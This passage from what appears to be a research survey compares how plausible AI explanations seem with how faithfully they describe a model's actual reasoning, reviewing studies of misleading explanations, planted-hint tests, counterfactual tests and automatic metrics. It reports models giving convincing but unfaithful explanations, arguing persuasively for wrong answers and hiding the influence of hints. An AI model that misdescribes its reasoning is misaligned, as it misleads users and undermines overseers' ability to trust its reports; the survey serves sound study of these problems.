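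Evidence on fluency is mostly indirect, like the weak correlation between grammar and acceptability in GPT-3's time. Sun and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by writing empty explanations that only combined the question with its answer, and trying to match the style of the human-written ones. Raters then chose which they would use to explain the answer to someone without the necessary background knowledge. They chose ECQA's human-written explanation for 73 of 100 questions and the empty one for nine, and rejected both for 14. When the human-written explanations came from CoS-E, raters rejected both for 92. This suggests that people can recognise an empty explanation when their instructions direct them to look for missing knowledge. Raters who chose GPT-3's restatement in the job question had a more general instruction to pick the better explanation.

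Tone and the appearance of evidence also affect trust. Fan and colleagues varied both, and found that citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every field. A neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. The most persuasive explanations of wrong answers therefore sounded as if an expert had written them. In live conversation, however, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with an AI persuader's success. This may be because compliments seem more natural in a chat than in a written explanation.

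Confident wording can influence AI judges too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), rewriting one candidate answer more assertively shifted the judges' verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points in the baseline set-up. Prompting the judges differently cut the shift to 2 points or less.

### Whether explanations improve people's answers

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested usefulness by having five people answer each question, read a model's explanation, and answer again. They took the majority answer each time. They counted an explanation as useful if the majority went from wrong to right, as not useful if the majority was wrong at the end, and as "unsure" if the majority was right both times. The table shows the results for three models, all now obsolete, on yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

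| Explanations from | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| T5-3B | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| T5-Large | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |

These categories don't show whether the explanations helped overall, because "not useful" covers both people who stayed wrong and people whom the explanation led from a right answer to a wrong one. The effect of GPT-3's explanations on accuracy could be anywhere from a 20.3-point gain, if they misled nobody, to a 5.5-point drop, if every "not useful" case was someone misled. Publishing separate figures for the two groups would show the actual effect.

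T5-Large answered the most questions correctly of the three models but had the lowest share of useful explanations. Across all the models, an explanation's usefulness was almost unrelated to whether the model had answered correctly or how similar the explanation was to the reference. Raters' judgements of how well an explanation supported the model's answer did not correlate with usefulness either, which makes sense because strong support for a wrong answer misleads people.

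A useful explanation can also be false. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model's explanation dated the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. The Harlem Renaissance flourished in the 1920s, but the false date led to the right answer, yes, and the explanation counted as useful.

Researchers need to show people both right and wrong answers to see what explanations do when the model is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation answered 17.2% of questions correctly, fewer than those who saw none. They were also more confident and rated the model's responses more highly.

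Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Few of the participants could solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each condition had 25 participants. Some saw R1's chain-of-thought reasoning, also called its reasoning trace.

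| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The paper's results are more favorable to traces and one-sided arguments than its conclusion, which is that both persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Compared with no explanation, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8, so they helped people tell the two apart. The share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is the paper's measure of false trust, was also highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with one-sided arguments and 40.9% with arguments on both sides.

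The study is too small to show whether the 3.8-point rise is a real effect or chance. Each figure in the table is based on about 100 judgements. Reliably detecting a rise of that size would take about 2,700 judgements of wrong answers per condition, or nearly 700 people judging four each.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI, R1, reached its answer. People called one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time and reasoning traces 56.5%. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they couldn't be a record of how R1 reached its answers.

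People did not consistently make better decisions when they rated an explanation as helpful. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The accuracy pattern reversed with arguments on both sides. People who found those arguments helpful judged 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 50.9% for those who didn't. People gave their ratings after deciding, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

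*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a type of explanation that AI judges in an earlier study had given an average quality score above 4 out of 5. The explanations described forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote them and then acted as the readers in five experiments. No people took part.

| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
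|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate errors after studying past examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the first four rows could be due to chance, though the study can't rule out a modest benefit. The drop in the last row is too large to be due to chance. The explanations described the corrupted data as if it made sense, which seems to have reassured the readers. In the second experiment, some readers got an explanation of a different week's forecast. They were right 45.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for readers with the correct explanation and 3.81 for those with none.

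People might benefit more from explanations than models do. The models already had the numbers that the explanations put into words, and models can easily read a table. Someone without statistical training may need the words. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers judged whether to trust someone or something in 12 questions, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. The group was very small, but the result shows that explanations sometimes help.

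### When being convincing is a legitimate aim

Researchers who optimise explanations for plausibility can reply that a correct explanation should be convincing. A doctor who recommends the right treatment but can't persuade the patient to take it has failed at part of the job. On this view, the problem in the studies above is the wrong answers, and persuasive explanations will do more good as models make fewer mistakes.

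Palod and colleagues' figures give this reply some support. Suppose a model is right with probability *a*. Compared with showing the answer alone, a one-sided argument changes the percentage of correct judgements by

13.6*a* − 3.8(1 − *a*)

Arguments on both sides raise acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and lower acceptance of wrong ones by 7.3, so they add 7.3 points to the share of answers people judge correctly, whatever the model's accuracy. One-sided arguments help more when the model is right more than 64% of the time, and they add 11.9 points when it is right 90% of the time. These estimates are rough, and people might behave differently with a more accurate model. The calculation also counts both kinds of mistake equally, but accepting a wrong diagnosis may be far worse than doubting a right one.

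The reply depends on the explanation being correct, which readers often can't check. Jones and colleagues found little sign that true claims are easier to argue for. Their participants answered science, logic and probability questions, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Without feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%.

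The case for persuasive explanations is strongest where people soon find out whether the answer was right, as when a programmer runs code that a model recommends. A patient may not know for years whether a model's advice was good. In cases like that, someone has to check the answer and the explanation separately before making them more persuasive, because a right answer can come with a false explanation.

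### Separating good reasons from good prose

A study that compares a fluent explanation with a clumsy one usually changes the reasons as well as the wording. To separate the two, researchers need to vary each while holding the other fixed. For the job question, they could use four explanations of "being employed":

| | Polished wording | Rough wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason | "Employers hire from among the people who apply." | "employers hires from who apply" |
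| Restates the answer | "Applying for a job can result in being employed." | "being employed applying for job" |

Suppose raters score explanations that give a reason 85 out of 100 when the wording is polished and 60 when it is rough, and score restatements of the answer 70 and 25. Adding a reason raises the score by 25 points on average (15 with polished wording, 35 with rough), and polishing the wording raises it by 35 (25 with a reason, 45 without). A study that compared only the polished restatement with the rough reason would find that the restatement scored 10 points higher, and readers might conclude that it explained the answer better. The comparison of GPT-3's fluent sentences with ECQA's more informative but less grammatical explanations has this problem.

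Researchers should also check that each rewrite changes only what they intended. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) shows one way to do this. Raters saw two texts making the same scientific claim, one written by a person and one by a model, and said which sounded more confident. The same kind of comparison could confirm that polishing an explanation hasn't added a reason.

The study also needs wrong answers. For the wrong answer "less sleep", a writer could argue that applicants lie awake worrying about interviews, again in polished and rough versions. Participants would accept or reject each answer, and a group recruited at the same time would see the answers without explanations. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones if it raises acceptance of the right answers more. If polishing the wording raises acceptance of both equally, it has made people more trusting but no better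 at spotting mistakes.

Separate groups should rate the explanations and judge the answers, so that accepting an answer doesn't raise the rating of its explanation.

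## Why a plausible explanation may not be faithful

An explanation can lead people to the right answer and still misdescribe how the model that wrote it reached its answer. Two models could both answer "being employed" to the job question, one because it connects applying for a job with getting hired, and the other because it always picks the last choice on the list. If both then write, "Applying for a job can result in being employed," that may be how the first model reached its answer, but it can't be how the second did. A rater has no basis for rating the two explanations differently, because the question, answer and explanation are the same both times.

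The example illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people can't judge faithfulness. Raters see only the input, the answer and the explanation, but faithfulness also depends on the computation that produced the answer. Anyone who understood that computation well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write faithful reference explanations to score models against. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness tests shouldn't use the correct answers to the task, because a good method should explain a model's mistakes as accurately as its successes.

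The argument doesn't show that plausible explanations are usually unfaithful. If most models relied on sensible reasons and reported them, a high rating would be decent evidence of faithfulness. To find out whether most models do this, researchers need a measure of faithfulness that doesn't rely on raters' opinions.

### Whether raters can spot inconsistent explanations

One objection is that raters can at least catch explanations that contradict the answer. In the Great Wall item, the explanation gave a length for the wall that was too short to connect the two teams' cities, yet the answer was "true". A rater with enough time would rate that explanation lower.

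But the contradiction doesn't show that the explanation was unfaithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful. The model may have compared the wall with the distance and got the comparison wrong, in which case the explanation is an accurate record of bad reasoning. Or it may have settled on "true" first and added the details afterwards. Raters can tell that the explanation is bad, but not which of these happened.

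The objection is stronger when people see more than one answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a model that was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws. Someone who knows little about football might accept either explanation alone. Together, they suggest that the position of the options determined the answer, which neither explanation mentions. But a person who compares the two is testing how the model behaves when the input changes, rather than rating an explanation.

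Asking raters directly about faithfulness doesn't solve the problem. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, annotators score highlights from 1 to 5 for plausibility, and again for how well they reflect what likely influenced the model. The annotators see the text, the highlights and the predicted label, so their second score can only be a guess about the model, and people will tend to guess that it used the words they would have used.

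### Deleting the highlighted words

If a highlight explanation is faithful, the model's answer should depend on the highlighted words. Suppose a model gives a film review a 95% probability of being negative and highlights "the acting was terrible". Deleting those words lowers the probability to 40%, a drop of 55 points. DeYoung and colleagues call this drop comprehensiveness, and a large drop is evidence that the explanation is faithful. Their other measure, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words. If the probability is then 90%, those words were nearly enough to produce the original prediction.

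Deleting highlighted words to test whether a model relied on them assumes that each part of the input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and do not endorse it. Suppose a review criticizes the acting and also calls the script dreadful, and the explanation highlights only the phrase about the acting. Either phrase may be enough for a negative label, so deleting the highlighted one may barely change the label's probability. The highlight would then fail the test even though the model used those words.

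Deletion also leaves broken sentences, and the model may be reacting to those. *ICE* (2026) tested highlights based on attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each word. It used two versions of the test, one that deleted words and one that replaced them with retrieved text. Scores near 50% mean the highlights did about as well as random words. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the score was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the same highlights looked faithful in one version and worse than random in the other. For a Qwen model on the same dataset, the two versions gave nearly the same score (77.3% and 77.5%).

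Herrewijnen and colleagues consider it unreliable to test large language models by removing the words an explanation cites. A model may still label a review correctly after every emotional word is removed, because it can draw on what it learned in training, or it may refuse to answer a garbled question. They accept, though, that if the answer stays the same without the words that supposedly caused it, this can be a sign that the explanation was unfaithful.

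### Changing the input and looking for a mention

Free-text explanations have no highlighted words to delete, so researchers change something in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with photographs. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and a model answers the same question about both versions. If the answer changes but neither explanation mentions the backpack, the explanations have left out something that affected the answer.

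A simple pass-or-fail score works badly when answers rarely change. If the answer changes for only four of 100 photographs, a model whose explanations never mention the missing object fails on those four but still scores 96%. The study therefore also measures how far the model's probabilities move. If the probabilities of three answers go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%, then 30 percentage points have moved from the first answer to the second. The second score is the correlation between the size of this shift and whether the explanations mention the object, which is zero if mentions are unrelated to the object's influence.

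In this test of eight models, explanations written after the answer tracked the influential objects better than reasoning written before it, even though the earlier reasoning can affect the answer. The simple score was often so close to its maximum that it hardly distinguished the two kinds of explanation.

The test counts any mention of an object as a claim that the object influenced the model's output. But an explanation that lists everything in the photograph will mention the backpack without indicating that it mattered. The correlational score reduces this problem, because such an explanation also mentions the unimportant objects. The test also requires the edit to remove only the object. Three annotators checked 60 pairs of images, and in 93.3% of their judgements the editor had removed the right object.

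### Planting a hint

Another test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation has left out the likely reason for the switch. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 300 questions and mentions the hint in 60 of those explanations, it has disclosed the hint in 20% of the switches.

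Researchers using this test know what changed the model's answer because they inserted the hint themselves. The test works only if models follow the hints. Resisting a hint is good, but it gives no evidence about whether the model's explanation is faithful. If a newer model changes its answer on only five questions, its disclosure rate rests on five cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. According to them, Claude Opus 4 was already showing signs of reliably ignoring such hints, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

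### Predicting answers to altered inputs

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict how the model will answer related questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it correctly says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

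The paper's main example is more realistic. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, so a rater would probably find it plausible. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 said no, which is inconsistent with its explanation.

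Chen, Zhong and colleagues had a model write new questions for each explanation. People inferred the answers the explanation implied and skipped questions where it implied none. Precision is the share of these inferred answers that matched the answers of the model that gave the explanation. The researchers also measured how varied the new questions were, since an explanation that applies to almost nothing else can have high precision without being informative.

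Precision can be high for the wrong reason. As *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out, it is hard to make sure that people rely on the explanation and not on their knowledge of the world. Mayne and colleagues therefore have observers predict the model's answer twice, with and without the explanation, and calculate

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

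If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%, meaning the explanations removed a third of the errors. The observers in this study were five language models, not people.

The altered inputs came from real records. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgment. The observer then predicts what the model will conclude about a patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. Using real records avoids the odd sentences that deletion produces, but the result depends on which records the researchers choose.

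Prediction tests also assume that a model treats similar inputs alike. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of variation between runs. For the open model Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would reach a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains some of the failures but not most of them.

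### Why the tests disagree

The model that always picks the last choice explains its answer "being employed" by saying that applying for a job can lead to employment. This explanation can pass some tests and fail others.

| Test | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "applying for job" from the question | The answer stays the same | Fails |
| Keep only "applying for job" and the choices | The answer stays the same | Passes |
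| Change "applying for" to "quitting" | The answer stays the same, so there is no change to mention | Passes |
| Move "being employed" to the top of the list | The answer changes, and the explanation doesn't mention the order | Fails |
| Add a hint that a professor favours "praise" | The model ignores the hint | No verdict |
| Predict the answer to a question about quitting a job | Observers expect a different answer, but the model picks "being employed" again | Fails |

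A researcher who ran only the second and third tests would call the explanation faithful. The fourth test reveals the problem only because someone thought to change the order of the choices.

Faithfulness tests can measure different properties. Agarwal and colleagues describe a test that cuts a model's reasoning short or adds mistakes to it, then checks whether the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning. But an account written after the fact can still be accurate, as when someone correctly explains a decision they made yesterday. Mayne and colleagues therefore distinguish causal faithfulness (whether the text helped produce the answer) from explanatory faithfulness (whether the text correctly describes the process).

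An accurate description of a model may not help readers predict its answers. A printout of all its weights would describe it completely, but no reader could predict anything from it. A false explanation can also predict answers well. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanations cite low income. If people in those postcodes usually have low incomes, the explanations will predict most refusals correctly.

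Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find the same weakness in a method that translates a model's internal state into English. The method checks each translation by having a second model reconstruct the state from the English. A translation can pass if it contains enough information to identify the state, even if it misdescribes what the state does.

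Jacovi and Goldberg expected such results. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it always leaves something out, and a determined researcher will always find an input where it fails. They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

### GPT-3's explanations of answers it got wrong

When Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 explain correct answers, the acceptability of its CommonsenseQA explanations averaged 0.5 whether or not GPT-3 could answer the questions on its own. For SNLI, the average was −0.1 where GPT-3's own answer was right and 0.1 where it was wrong. The researchers concluded that GPT-3's explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use.

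The result proves that a model can write an acceptable reason for an answer it would not have given. An acceptable explanation therefore does not guarantee that the model would have chosen that answer, let alone for that reason.

This result does not prove that GPT-3 misdescribed its own decisions, because the prompt supplied the answer and GPT-3 had no decision to report. To test faithfulness, the researchers would have needed explanations of the answers GPT-3 actually chose, and some evidence of what led to them. The ratings also differed somewhat depending on whether GPT-3 had got the question right. When it had, raters found that the CommonsenseQA explanations supported the answer better. The average acceptability ratings were equal, but with only about 125 CommonsenseQA questions in each group, the true averages could differ by up to about 0.2.

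Chen, Zhong and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and forced it to explain the wrong answer. They then measured precision, which is how often people who read an explanation correctly inferred the model's answers to new questions. Precision was 83.4% for the model's normal explanations and 38.2% for the forced ones, which is worse than guessing between yes and no. So a prediction test can easily detect that a model is explaining an answer it wouldn't give. Nobody had raters judge the forced explanations, so it isn't known whether ratings would have fallen as well.

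### Comparing ratings with faithfulness scores

The same study has the most direct comparison of plausibility and precision, though its models are now obsolete. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each explained their answers to yes-or-no questions in two ways, by reasoning before the answer and by explaining it afterwards, which gave four explanations per question. People rated how plausible each one was, and the researchers checked whether the more plausible explanations were also more precise. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks. Raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.388 and 0.376, so a complete lack of agreement among raters does not explain the near-zero result.

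Chen, Zhong and colleagues argue that noise can't explain a correlation so close to zero. They are probably right that there is no strong relationship, but noise could be hiding a modest one. Each precision score is based on only a handful of new questions, and the four kinds of explanation had similar average precision, from 76.8% to 83.9%. Raters who can't rank decent explanations by precision might still be able to tell them from terrible ones. A better test would mix normal and forced explanations and have people rate both without knowing which was which.

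Several later studies compare plausibility and faithfulness without asking anyone to rate an explanation. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had four models classify film reviews and highlight the words that supported their answers. They measured plausibility as the overlap between these highlights and people's, using Cohen's kappa. For three of the models, kappa on the English reviews was between 0.53 and 0.60. They also calculated highlights with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network to score how much each input word contributed. Those highlights had little or no overlap with people's.

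Despite that large gap in plausibility, the two kinds of highlights were about equally faithful when the researchers masked the words and measured the drop in probability. Words marked by people who had never seen the models were about as faithful too. The test therefore probably measures which words matter for the task, and it can't show that a model's explanations draw on any special information about how it reached its answer.

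Brandl and Eberle's comparison has some limits. They collected highlights only for correct answers, and they had to limit how many words the models could highlight because, without clear instructions, the models returned about 80% of each review. The calculated highlights may also have been at a disadvantage, since many of the highest-scoring words were in the instructions and not in the text being classified. The models agreed with people much less on news articles about forced labour, which were a harder task. For the category "abuse of vulnerability", kappa was between 0.06 and 0.16.

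Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on three tasks. The models' explanations largely correlated with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision process. The researchers think that when a model picks out important words, it is guessing from its training data what an explanation should look like. They also asked models how the input would have to change for the answer to change, but the suggested edits often didn't change the answer. Anyone can check this kind of explanation by making the edit. Generating several edits and keeping one that worked solved the problem.

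*ICE* calculated the correlation between overlap and faithfulness across individual explanations on e-SNLI, for two kinds of calculated highlights and three models. All six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04. Each used 351 to 493 explanations, so true correlations much above 0.13 are unlikely. This is good evidence that overlap can't be used to measure faithfulness on this dataset, at least for those highlights and that faithfulness test.

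### What newer models' explanations reveal

Mayne and colleagues found results more favourable to explanations. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs about health, business and ethics, and every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

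The next experiment replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If the gain came from a model's knowledge of itself, most of the gain should have disappeared.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
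| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders can't work out from their answers. But about nine tenths of the benefit came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whoever wrote it. Models probably use similar criteria for tasks like these, so a good guess about one is often right about another. Plausibility therefore has some value as evidence, because a plausible explanation will often be roughly true when a model relies on the same reasons most people or models would.

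Plausibility is least useful when the model does something unexpected. Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations from the ten models listed in detail were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men. Most raters would find the first explanation reasonable, and only the second scenario shows that the stated principle didn't determine the model's choice.

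Explanations also helped least on ethical dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more often misleading if the second person had a different education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The failures therefore don't look like a systematic attempt to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have trouble describing how they weigh the most relevant facts.

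### Making explanations more convincing

Training a model to write explanations that people like could make them more faithful, less faithful or neither. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback already favours plausibility and may reduce faithfulness, but they did not test this experimentally.

Prompting can make explanations more plausible but less faithful by changing only how they are presented. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited an input to show what would change their own answer. Guiding them with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but less likely to change the model's answer. Larger models did better on both counts, so plausibility and faithfulness can also rise together when the model itself improves.

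Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers to recognise clothes pasted onto photographs and to produce explanations that match human markings. In one version, the colour of a square in the corner usually indicated the right answer during training, so a classifier could learn to rely on the square and ignore the clothes. At test time the colour was random.

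Some classifiers were penalized when their explanations highlighted anything other than the clothes. This increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Other methods changed the training images instead, for example by showing only the clothes, and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither approach reliably made the explanations more faithful in tests that altered the image. The penalty mostly taught the classifiers to produce better-looking explanations, while many of them kept using the shortcut. These were small classifiers with heat maps for explanations, so the results suggest that language models could have the same problem but don't show whether they do.

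The best evidence on language models comes from Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from different stages of training. Mayne and colleagues found signs that its explanations became more faithful during post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is evidence against the view that post-training always makes explanations less faithful. But post-training changes many things at once, and nobody rated how readable or convincing the explanations were at each stage.

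A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding only one of them for reasoning that people rate highly. Raters would then judge both copies' reasoning, and observers would use it to predict each copy's answers to altered questions. If the rewarded copy's reasoning got higher ratings but didn't lead to better predictions, the reward would have made the reasoning more persuasive but no more faithful.

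### What explanations should aim for

Results like these support the view that plausibility should not be a target. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because an unconvincing one would at least make the judge hesitate. They argue that researchers should measure plausibility separately from faithfulness, not that plausibility is worthless. Chen, Zhong and colleagues add that if ratings don't track precision, rewarding models for higher ratings may not make their explanations more accurate.

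Sun treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility as complementary. Faithfulness alone isn't enough, because a printout of a model's weights would be faithful but people couldn't understand it. On this view, researchers should first establish that an explanation is faithful, then make it readable and check that the rewriting hasn't changed its content. Agarwal and colleagues think the right balance between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the use. A doctor who relies on a model's diagnosis needs to know what the diagnosis was based on, while someone using a model to learn a subject may mainly need an explanation that makes sense.

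A third position is that explanations should be judged by what people can do with them. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to examine, not as reports of its reasoning. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who can assess the evidence without knowing how the model found it. Herrewijnen and colleagues still call faithfulness a necessary complement to usefulness, arguing that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

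Jacovi and Goldberg's example shows that usefulness can't replace faithfulness as a measure. In it, a system highlights random nouns and verbs when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions. The highlights would be useful even though none of them would accurately show what the system relied on.

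That system would be good enough for someone who only has to decide whether to accept an answer, but not for someone who has to act on the reason. If the bank's model rejects an applicant because of their postcode but the explanation cites low income, the applicant may spend a year working extra hours, and the model will reject them again if they still live in the same place.

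## Replacing raters with automatic metrics and AI judges

Human ratings are the direct way to measure plausibility, though they can't measure faithfulness. Collecting them is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for programs that predict the ratings people would give. *e-ViL* found it too expensive to have people compare every version of a model during development, so it used automatic scores to choose the training settings and human raters only for the final comparison.

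### Comparing wording with a reference explanation

The oldest automatic metrics compare an explanation with a reference. In one example, the question is whether a girl is happy, the answer is yes, and the reference is "Because she has a big smile on her face." The table shows two other explanations with their F1 scores, the measure of word overlap used earlier for highlights.

| Explanation | Words shared with the reference | F1 |
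|---|---|---|
| "Because her team just scored a goal" | 3 | 0.38 |
| "Because she has a big frown on her face" | 8 | 0.89 |

The good explanation shares only "because", "her" and "a" with the reference. The bad one changes a single word and reverses the meaning.

*e-ViL* tested ten metrics on 3,566 model-written explanations that people had rated. The table gives four of the metrics' Spearman correlations with the human scores. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words, and METEOR also accepts synonyms. BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model assigns to words. BLEURT is a model trained to predict how people would score a text against a reference.

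| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

BERTScore had the highest overall correlation with human ratings, but it was only 0.293. Disagreement between raters accounts for some of the shortfall, because no metric can predict noise. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.30, the average of three would have a reliability of 0.56. A perfect metric would then correlate with that average at √0.56, or 0.75, which is well above BERTScore's result.

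The metrics did worst on VCR, where explanations of film scenes often involve guesses about people's motives, so the same answer can have many good explanations. They did best on VQA-X, where explanations are simpler. A metric that looks adequate on easy questions may therefore be almost useless on harder ones.

### Classifiers trained on raters' verdicts

A classifier can learn from people's verdicts instead of comparing texts. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model as a filter. Given a question, an answer and an explanation, it estimates the probability that people would accept the explanation. For each task, they trained it on about 4,500 explanations with three votes each.

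The researchers tested the filter by having it pick one of GPT-3's five explanations for each question. A pick counted as correct if all three raters had accepted it. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

| How the explanation was picked | CommonsenseQA | SNLI, original raters | SNLI, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6 | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| Most probable according to GPT-3 | 52.0 | 32.0 | 31.6 |
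| Classifier that saw only the explanation | 47.3 | 30.9 | 27.8 |
| Full classifier | 59.9 | 38.7 | 35.0 |
| Best possible | 82.0 | 52.4 | 46.4 |

The best possible result is below 100% because some questions had no explanation that all three raters accepted. The filter scored lower with new raters, but relative to the best possible result it worked about as well for both groups, finding 74% of the available acceptable explanations with the original raters and 75% with the new ones.

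The third row is less encouraging. A classifier that saw only the explanation achieved more than half of the full classifier's improvement over random picking on CommonsenseQA, and about two thirds on SNLI. Nobody can tell whether an explanation justifies an answer without seeing the question, so much of the difference between good and bad explanations must have been visible in the text alone, such as whether the explanation was grammatical or generally true. Newer models write fluently nearly all the time, so these clues may no longer separate their good explanations from their bad ones.

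### Measuring how much an explanation adds

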